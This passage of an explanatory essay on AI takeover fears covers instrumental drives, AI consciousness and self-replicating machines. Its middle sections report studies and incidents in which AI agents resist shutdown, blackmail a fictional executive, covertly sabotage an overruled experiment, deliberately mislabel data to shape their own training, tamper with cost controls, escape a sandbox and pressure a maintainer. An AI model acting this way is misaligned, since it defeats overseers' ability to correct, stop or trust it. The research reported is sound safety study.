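| Improving itself | Better algorithms play better chess | Redesign itself |

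The table contains most of Will Wright's chain from 2010, but in a different order. The goal comes first, and copying and improvement follow from it. Self-awareness comes last, and only as a working self-model, because a robot that redesigns itself needs an accurate description of how it works but doesn't need to feel anything.

Omohundro extends the same logic beyond machines to companies, insect hives and bacteria in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A company tries to avoid bankruptcy and acquire resources even though it, unlike the people who run it, has no feelings.

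A machine whose goal is to turn itself off is an exception, because it has no reason to protect itself. Omohundro describes these aims as tendencies that a system acts on unless something contradicts them, so a robot with other values built in might leave the banks alone. The machine also has to be able to make plans about the world outside its task. An ordinary chess program never resists being closed, because it considers only moves on the board. Researchers have tested whether more general AI systems resist.

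The philosopher David Thorstad questions the argument at a more basic level. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he quotes Bostrom's version, which says that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad challenges the use of this idea to predict that AI will seek power, because something can be useful without being worth the trouble. Most people would find a million dollars useful, but very few rob a bank to get it. The coffee robot presses its button because Russell set up the example so that pressing it had no downside and reliably worked, whereas real attempts to seize power have downsides and can fail.

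### Intelligence and consciousness as separate scales

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), Rufin VanRullen, who works on AI systems inspired by theories of consciousness, imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and consciousness on the other. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and consciousness as subjective experience, setting aside a system's ability to monitor or describe itself. On this graph, the danger to humanity rises with intelligence, and a change in consciousness alone does not affect it.

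He thinks people confuse intelligence with consciousness because cleverer animals seem to have richer inner lives. So when people see AI becoming more capable, they expect it to become conscious as well.

VanRullen placed the AI systems of 2025 fairly low on both axes. He doubts they are conscious because he thinks they lack what he calls grounding. People know the word "chocolate" from reading and conversation, but they also connect it with a taste, a smell, and perhaps a grandmother who made hot chocolate. Language models learn the word mainly from the words around it, and he thinks later additions such as image processing don't fully make up for this. He assumes that experience requires grounding and that current AI lacks it, but says neither assumption is proven.

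He expected more disagreement about placing AI low on the intelligence axis, and AI has advanced a good deal since, but his argument doesn't depend on where current systems belong. He imagines a magic wand, like the fairy's in *Pinocchio*, that makes an AI conscious without making it more intelligent. If he waved it over a system with the intelligence of a mouse, the system would become conscious but still could not design a weapon or outwit an army. Its new feelings might matter a great deal to the machine, but humanity would be no less safe.

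The wand is more worrying over a very capable machine. Such a machine would already be dangerous if it had the wrong goals, but feelings could still give it a new motive. VanRullen accepts a version of this: people might mistreat a conscious AI because they did not believe it was conscious, and a harmless system might turn against them as a result. That is close to the plot of *R.U.R.*

He also describes two ways in which consciousness could change the overall picture.

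**Consciousness might make AI safer.** A being that has felt pain may be less willing to cause it. VanRullen thinks empathy requires consciousness, so a conscious AI might avoid hurting people because it cared about them, not only because its training discouraged it. At least two companies had goals along these lines when he wrote. But consciousness does not guarantee empathy, and he notes that humans, who are conscious, have created most of the threats to humanity so far. In *R.U.R.*, Helena Glory hoped that robots with feelings would hate people less, but the robots revolted.

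**High intelligence might require consciousness.** Scientists have linked consciousness to abilities such as careful reasoning, forming concepts and checking one's own thinking. If some of these abilities require consciousness, making unconscious systems larger will eventually stop improving them. Companies competing to build more capable AI would then end up building conscious AI, perhaps by accident. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy". In that case, a machine would have to be conscious to take over, as the popular story assumes, but because consciousness would give it the ability to take over rather than the wish.

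If both possibilities were true, every machine clever enough to threaten people would also be too kind to do it. VanRullen says this is probably wishful thinking. His main conclusion is that researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should watch what AI systems can do and what goals they have. This conclusion also suits him, since it implies that research like his own adds no immediate danger of extinction, but that doesn't make his argument any weaker.

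The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to build AI that cannot be conscious, which he thinks would be safer. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), he argues that an AI with proof that it was not conscious would have no selfish moral reason to resist being shut down. It might reason that its survival doesn't matter, since nobody is there to lose anything. An AI that believed it was conscious could instead conclude that its welfare outweighed humans'.

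Hoel's argument depends mostly on what the machine believes about itself. An unconscious AI that wrongly believed it could suffer might defend itself just as firmly, which is why he wants proof. His solution would not stop the coffee robot, which protects itself so that it can get the coffee. Hoel accepts that an unconscious AI could still have unselfish reasons to resist shutdown, and that other dangers would remain.

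### Why would a machine want to dominate anyone?

Some critics think the fear of a takeover confuses intelligence with ambition. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Jet planes fly better than eagles, he pointed out, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. He argued that human intelligence comes with a desire for power because humans evolved by competing with each other. Engineers, in his view, could just as easily design machines like the shmoos in an American comic strip, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

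Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't try to dominate each other. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun added that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. AI never had to evolve, so they saw no reason for it to have a survival instinct.

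This is a good answer to Kevin Warwick's comparison with humans and animals, and to films in which a computer becomes conscious and immediately wants to rule. But it doesn't answer Russell, whose coffee robot has no wish to dominate anyone. Russell's argument relies on Pinker's distinction, because if intelligence and goals are separate, making a machine more intelligent will not by itself give it good goals.

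Pinker replied to stories about machines that follow a harmless order too far, such as Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He thought these stories required engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine also had to be able to rearrange atoms but unable to understand what people meant by "make paperclips".

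The argument about understanding is weaker than it looks, because a machine could know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else, just as a salesman may understand that a customer needs a small car and still sell him a large one. Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting allows for this. His argument about foolish engineers is harder to dismiss, and it became the main point of disagreement in the 2019 discussion.

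LeCun argued there that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said people would build robots with penalties for hurting anyone, just as they build cars with brakes. He added that the coffee robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true if the job is a single cup, but a robot whose job is to win as many chess games as possible would still have a reason to protect itself after each game. Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor plan for a robot, because they would fight back. The risk of a fight should deter a weak machine more than a strong one. He also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone alive. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

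They also disagreed about Facebook, which LeCun said had once designed its systems to maximise clicks and had later stopped. Russell said this proved his point, since a large company full of clever people had given a powerful system the wrong goal. The example also gives LeCun some support, because the company noticed and changed the goal. The difficult question is whether people could do the same with a machine that had reasons to prevent the change.

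Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can give machines the right values, and how sure they need to be. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take even a 0.1% risk with humanity's survival. None of them argued that the answer depended on whether the machines could feel.

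Heylighen raises a different problem for Russell's argument. A machine that maximises a single score would have to work out how every possible action affects that score, and the real world has far too many possibilities for any computer to check. He adds that language models learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge, which makes them quite different from a robot that knows only about coffee.

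This makes the coffee robot a poor model of current AI and gives us reason to doubt that such systems will pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. But a machine does not have to calculate everything to predict that being switched off will interrupt its work. Heylighen also accepts that AI systems can form goals of their own to carry out the goals users give them, and these are instrumental goals.

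### Does it matter whether computers can feel?

Some scientists believe ordinary computers will never be conscious, whatever programs they run. According to VanRullen, this follows from integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a system's physical structure, and from biological naturalism, which links it to living things. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists several other prominent researchers who think conscious AI is far off, if possible at all. He also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 60% expected it by 2100. Schwitzgebel himself thinks people will not know the answer in time.

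If the sceptics are right that computers cannot be conscious, nobody needs to worry about making one suffer, but the coffee robot would still press the button. Their view would rule out a takeover only if high intelligence also required consciousness, because then computers could never become intelligent enough. That would be reassuring, but it depends on two disputed theories both being true.

Hinton takes the opposite view. "I believe they're already conscious," he said of current AI models in a June 2026 interview described in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He has explained this with the example of a chatbot that misjudges an object's position because something has distorted its view. When someone tells it what happened, the chatbot might say it had the "subjective experience" of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using the phrase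 just as people do. But the example mainly shows that a machine could describe its own mistake, which takes a working self-model. It doesn't show that being wrong would feel like anything to the machine.

If Hinton is right, the awakening that people fear has already happened, and no takeover followed. That doesn't make future systems safe, since they may be far more capable. Bastian Rieck, a machine learning researcher, argues in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)* that consciousness is crucial to how people should treat AI, but not to whether AI could destroy them. Hinton also seems to keep the two subjects apart. He said he doesn't talk much about AI being conscious because it puts people off his warnings about safety.

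## Can a machine think for itself and disobey?

People who doubt that robots could take over often say that robots do only what people program them to do. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued this in 2010, and several of the scientists who answer schoolchildren's questions agree. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, made the same argument in 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

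Alan Turing wrote in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that machines often surprised him. He thought people who denied this were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Yet a person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without knowing how to win. A machine can surprise people without disobeying them, however, as a pocket calculator does when someone has guessed the answer wrong.

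Turing's other reply has held up better. He suggested building a machine with a mind more like a child's and teaching it with rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

### Written programs and trained models

A payroll program deducts tax because a programmer wrote a line of code for that. If it deducts too much, somebody can find the line and correct it. A large language model has no such line for each thing it does. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusts automatically.

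In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. Suppose a sentence ends with "tea" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of its error is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The training program changes the weights slightly to reduce this error. If "tea" now gets a probability of 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. Developers then train the model on good answers to instructions and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* says that model's first-stage data included web pages, computer code, images, audio and video, and its later data included instructions, human preferences and examples of tool use.

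So the reassurance is true of the computer, which carries out its code exactly, but we can't use it to predict how the model will behave. Even a direct order isn't carried out the way a line of code is. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs." The instruction becomes part of the text the model responds to, and makes some responses more likely without guaranteeing them.

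This does not mean that the model thinks for itself. "Thinking for itself" could mean choosing its own steps, working for a long time without help, forming smaller goals along the way, refusing or evading an instruction, or setting its own final goals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Choosing steps and working alone

AI agents already choose their own steps. An agent repairing a faulty program can decide which files to read, what to change and which tests to run. According to the Israeli news report *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (ynet), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in October 2026, scored 77.9% on a test of complex programming tasks and 51.3% on a test of business tasks that an agent must carry out from start to finish.

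Controlling a robot is a harder test. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could complete a set of tasks with a robot dog without human help. The model got stuck working out how to connect to the dog. Newer models did better when the company repeated the test.

The best-known measure of how much agents can do alone is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR calculates. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals did many of the same tasks as the agents, mostly in software, while METR timed them. METR then fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

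p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

The name is a little misleading, because the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable because its tasks were no longer suitable. These tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

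People are still heavily involved in messier work. The news site Decrypt (October 2026) reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Choosing the next step well is evidently not enough for an AI to do the whole job alone.

### When a smaller goal breaks the rules

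An agent with a long task has to form smaller goals, such as finding a file before summarising it. Forming these goals is harmless until one of them conflicts with the agent's instructions.

To see how often that happens, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer jobs. In one, the agent had to save a long-running piece of work before a cost-control system ended it. The rules allowed the agent to export the work or request more time, but it could also interfere with the cost controls. The researchers ran each model three times on each job under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The conditions varied details such as how clear the rules were and whether the approved method worked.

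The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. The 5.1% slightly overstates disobedience because two of the eight conditions permitted the shortcut. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The coffee robot in Stuart Russell's example behaves similarly, because it interferes with people only when that helps it get the coffee.

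Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks done by coding agents and used the results to build a monitor. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company said most of the incidents flagged so far came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, not from deliberate action against Google.

### Refusing to stop

In the most famous test of disobedience, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. They ran more than 100,000 trials in total.

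According to Thorstad's (2026) summary of the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But they had been instructed to finish the problems and had no instruction to allow shutdown. When the researchers added one, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

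A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system, which would be strange if they had been trying to save their own lives. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have attributed shutdown resistance to the need to finish a task, not to self-awareness.

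Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the test. But unclear instructions don't fully explain the resistance. *The Law of Stop* points out that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages.

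Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a big red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

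Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, closer to ordinary work, in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into records of programming work and looked at what seven models did next. They used 150 tasks or recorded sessions and six wordings of the request, inserted at ten points in each record, for 63,000 tests in all. The agents could also check a digital signature to see whether the request came from somebody with authority.

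The models failed to comply about 2% of the time overall. Some agents carried on because they doubted the request, and others because they prioritized the task or had nearly finished it. After a warning that its budget was running out and that it must stop, the model Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

Some agents continued even after confirming that the shutdown request was genuine. In the sessions taken from real developers' work, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after this confirmation. Not all the failures in those sessions were defiance, since in nearly a fifth of them the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing the shutdown.

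The researchers also ran tests without the signature check and hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
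| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at obeying real requests, but the last column shows that it also obeyed most of the fake ones. Any stranger who could insert a sentence into a file could have stopped it. Qwen ignored every fake request, but it also ignored nearly half of the real ones when it had no way to check them. An agent that obeys everyone isn't safe either, so a useful test of obedience has to check whose orders the agent follows.

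### Blackmail and sabotage in fictional companies

"Agentic Misalignment", a 2025 study by Anthropic, tested models that each managed email for a fictional company. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96 of 100 trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. The researchers had deliberately left the models almost no other way to avoid the shutdown, so these rates do not show how often an email assistant would blackmail a real employer.

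Anthropic later reduced the problem through training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A low score on one test may only show that a model has learned how to behave on that test.

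The researchers had more success when they taught reasons along with actions. In one experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the AI advised a person with an ethical problem worked just as well, even though the AI was not facing the problem itself.

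Anthropic also supported a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI laboratory where an agent had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and a manager had overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Only one other model interfered secretly, and only once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stopped or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, but told the team.

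These rates also need caution because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, so it may have suited those models' weaknesses. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

### Goals that nobody gave

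A machine would be most independent if it set its own final goals, and there is little evidence that machines do this. The agent in the fictional laboratory did act against its manager's wishes, but the researchers had written its earlier objections into the story.

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives better evidence. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 conversations, the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the work would help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers then changed what they told the models about how they would use the labels.

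When researchers said they would use the "non-compliant" label to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 judgements. When they said they would instead discourage the behaviour labelled "compliant", it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. The conversations were the same, so the stated consequence caused the change. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, though the researchers had chosen conversations about values that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

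The researchers also let the models decline to give a label. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

Nobody had told these models to protect the refusals, so they were partly acting on a goal that nobody gave them. But the goal probably came from the ethical values Anthropic trains Claude to have. People also get many of their values from their upbringing, and we don't usually conclude that their goals belong to their parents. The experiment shows that a learned value can override an instruction, but not that a model can invent a new purpose and pursue it for months.

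### Incidents outside the experiments

Some agents have also caused trouble outside planned tests of disobedience. Lynch and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an AI agent with the job of contributing code proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

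In the autumn of 2026, ynet reported, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, that OpenAI was investigating dozens of cases in which agents had taken unwanted actions. In one case, an agent connected to the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be completely isolated. The monitoring system detected the connection within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent continued for more than two hours.

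Anthropic disclosed in September that an early version of Claude had broken into outside computer systems during testing in January. The company discovered this only in August, despite an earlier check.

None of these agents needed a new final goal to cause trouble. We cannot tell from these incidents how common such behaviour is, because nobody reports the tasks that went normally. But they show that an agent can cross a boundary outside a planned test, and that people may not find out for months.

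### Are the models acting out science fiction?

Language models are trained on many stories about machines that turn on people. When researchers tell a model that someone plans to shut it down at 5 p.m., and give it details of a scandal involving that person, it may simply continue the story. The Next Web (2026) wrote about this blackmail test: "Claude did what the stories said it would do." If that is right, the test may show the influence of science fiction more than what machines want.

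Anthropic largely agrees. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. In a fuller account, Kutasov and colleagues also attribute it to a gap in the company's training. Most of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations without any examples of an agent using tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

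To test the explanation, researchers trained a model on newly written stories about AIs that behave well. The model misbehaved less on the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's intended values reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the original blackmail, just as a medicine can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of that medicine.

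Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch on different text, about 550 billion pieces each. The first version used ordinary internet text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth used ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AIs behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the total.

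Each model then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, choosing between a good answer and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. Only some of the questions covered the same situations as the artificial documents.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, same situations as the documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
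|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So what a model reads about AI can affect how it answers. When the effect is harmful, researchers call it *self-fulfilling misalignment*. But the extra bad examples had a fairly small effect, and only on questions that matched them, while good examples had a much larger effect that carried over to new questions.

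The researchers then gave all four models the same further training in how to behave as assistants. The model trained on good examples still did best. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training. The researchers suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct later, though some other ways of adding these documents did cause lasting harm.

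The experiment can't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The text the researchers removed included news and technical discussion, and the artificial documents included research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. The models also only chose between written answers, which is very different from taking an action such as sending a threatening email.

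Knowing these stories may sometimes restrain a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's safety report, quotes the model reasoning that it must not sabotage some software because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. But a model that behaves well to avoid appearing in a paper might behave differently if it thought nobody was writing one.

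The role-play objection is a good reason to doubt the highest rates. A plot with a secret affair and a deadline is much more like a film than ordinary office work is, and models broke the rules far less often in the more realistic tests. But the behaviour can still do harm even if the model is playing a role. A ransom note read out on stage threatens nobody, but the same words sent from a real email account could frighten the recipient, whatever the sender intended. *The Law of Stop* makes the related point that a model's output does nothing until a program executes it, and that agents run inside programs that execute their output.

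Claude Opus 4 seems to have been more dangerous when it appeared to take the blackmail scenario seriously than when it appeared to treat it as a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These figures depend on what the model wrote about its beliefs, which may not be accurate.

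## Can machines make copies of themselves?

Computer programs have copied themselves from one machine to another for decades, and in 2026 some AI models did the same in tests. A few robots can assemble another robot like themselves, but only from finished parts that people give them. So the step in Will Wright's 2010 scenario where machines start producing more machines is fairly realistic for software but still a long way off for robots.

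### Why doubling frightens people

A factory that makes ten robots a day will have made 3,650 after a year. Robots that build robots would multiply much faster in the long run, because every new robot could start building too. If *N₀* machines double in number every *T* years, then after *t* years their number is:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

In a famous example from his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

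Drexler was writing about nanotechnology, by which he meant building things molecule by molecule. He worried that tiny replicators might escape and feed on the natural world. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes his description of artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. This danger became known as "grey goo".

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much wider audience with an essay in Wired magazine. He traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and John Searle, the philosopher of the Chinese room, objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy's argument doesn't depend on which of them was right, because he feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology for another reason,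 which was that their products might all copy themselves. He wrote that "one bot can become many," whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Joy also thought that these technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected that small groups would be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone, without large facilities.

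This part of Joy's argument is weakest for robots. He had helped design three families of microprocessors, and modern microprocessors are made in one of the most expensive kinds of factory in the world. Someone who knows exactly how a chip works still can't make one at home. He also thought that molecular machines able to build almost anything were quite likely within twenty years, but none had appeared by the end of 2020.

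Drexler later revised his warning. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanotechnology does not need free-roaming replicators. A machine that moved around outdoors, found its own raw materials and copied itself would be harder to design than a small desktop factory supplied with prepared chemicals, and worse at making things. Engineers would therefore have no reason to build anything like grey goo while developing useful nanotechnology, and would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. Drexler and Phoenix still thought that somebody might build a dangerous replicator on purpose, and wanted to prohibit this. Drexler told the journal Nature that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

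### Von Neumann's plan

It is not obvious that a machine can copy itself. To do so, it seems to need a complete plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so the plan would have to contain a plan of itself, and so on forever.

The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in the late 1940s. His design has three parts and a tape that holds a description of a machine:

1. The *constructor*, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
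2. The *copier*, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. The *controller*, C, starts the constructor, then starts the copier, and then puts the new tape into the new machine.

Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, writes the constructor's job in symbols. If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, then:

A + φ(X) → X

Now suppose that the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller themselves. The constructor builds a new A, B and C. The copier duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. There are now two complete machines where there was one:

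(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two machines, each with its own φ(A + B + C)

*From Idea to Reality* explains that this avoids the endless series of plans because the machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. It's like a cook who bakes a cake from a recipe card and then photocopies the card for a friend. The card doesn't need to include a picture of itself, because the photocopier works on any card.

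Living cells do something very similar. They read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

Von Neumann's machine could also evolve. Suppose its tape describes an extra part, such as a drill. If a copying mistake changes that description, the next machine and all its descendants will have the changed drill. Most such changes would be useless or harmful, but a few might help. Samuel Butler had imagined machines evolving with human help, and von Neumann showed how they could pass on changes by themselves.

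The scheme shows that self-replication is logically possible. But in his first version, von Neumann assumed that the machine was surrounded by plenty of simple parts, and he did not address who would make them.

### Who makes the parts?

Engineers call the share of its own parts that a system can make its *closure*. It is often measured by weight:

closure = weight of the parts the system makes ÷ total weight of the parts it needs

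A 60 kg robot that can make 57 kg of itself has a closure of 95%, but the missing 3 kg might include the computer chips and motors, without which the rest wouldn't work. The last few per cent are usually the hardest to make, because they tend to need the most specialised factories.

NASA studied the problem in the summer of 1980. The report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed a factory on the Moon that could mine lunar soil, turn it into parts and build more of the factory. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes the factory's duplicates as capable of replicating in turn, so they would meet the strict definition of self-replication. The attraction was that NASA would need to launch only the first factory, a "seed" that Freitas (1981) put at 100 tons. If each factory took a year to copy itself, one seed would become 1,024 factories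 in ten years.

Even on paper, people would have to supply the factory's seed, its design and, at least at first, small parts that are hard to make, such as microchips. Engineers call these parts "vitamins" because the system needs small amounts of them and cannot make its own. The study hoped to see a lunar factory operating early in the twenty-first century, but nobody has built one.

More recent proposals face the same difficulty. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* suggests 3D printing with plastic, metal, glass and ceramic to make almost anything from lunar materials. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* describes a plan for machines to build the frame of a space settlement, but calls complete closure "very challenging" and leaves the production of solar cells and microelectronics to the people who move in.

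Researchers have built machines that copy themselves, but they avoided the difficulty of making complex parts by supplying them ready-made. In 2005, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell built robots from 10 cm cubes that could swivel and grip each other with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Each cube contained a motor and the complete program for copying. The researchers had to place new cubes where the robot could reach them, and the table supplied electricity.

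In 2021, a team from the University of Vermont, Tufts and Harvard reported that xenobots, which are made from living frog cells instead of metal, could copy themselves. Each xenobot is a clump of about 3,000 cells that swims around a dish. When the researchers added loose frog stem cells, the xenobots pushed them into piles, and some of the piles grew into new xenobots that could do the same. Round xenobots usually stopped after one or two generations, but a computer search found a Pac-Man shape that could continue for up to four. Xenobots cannot make frog cells, so they stop reproducing when the researchers stop adding more cells.

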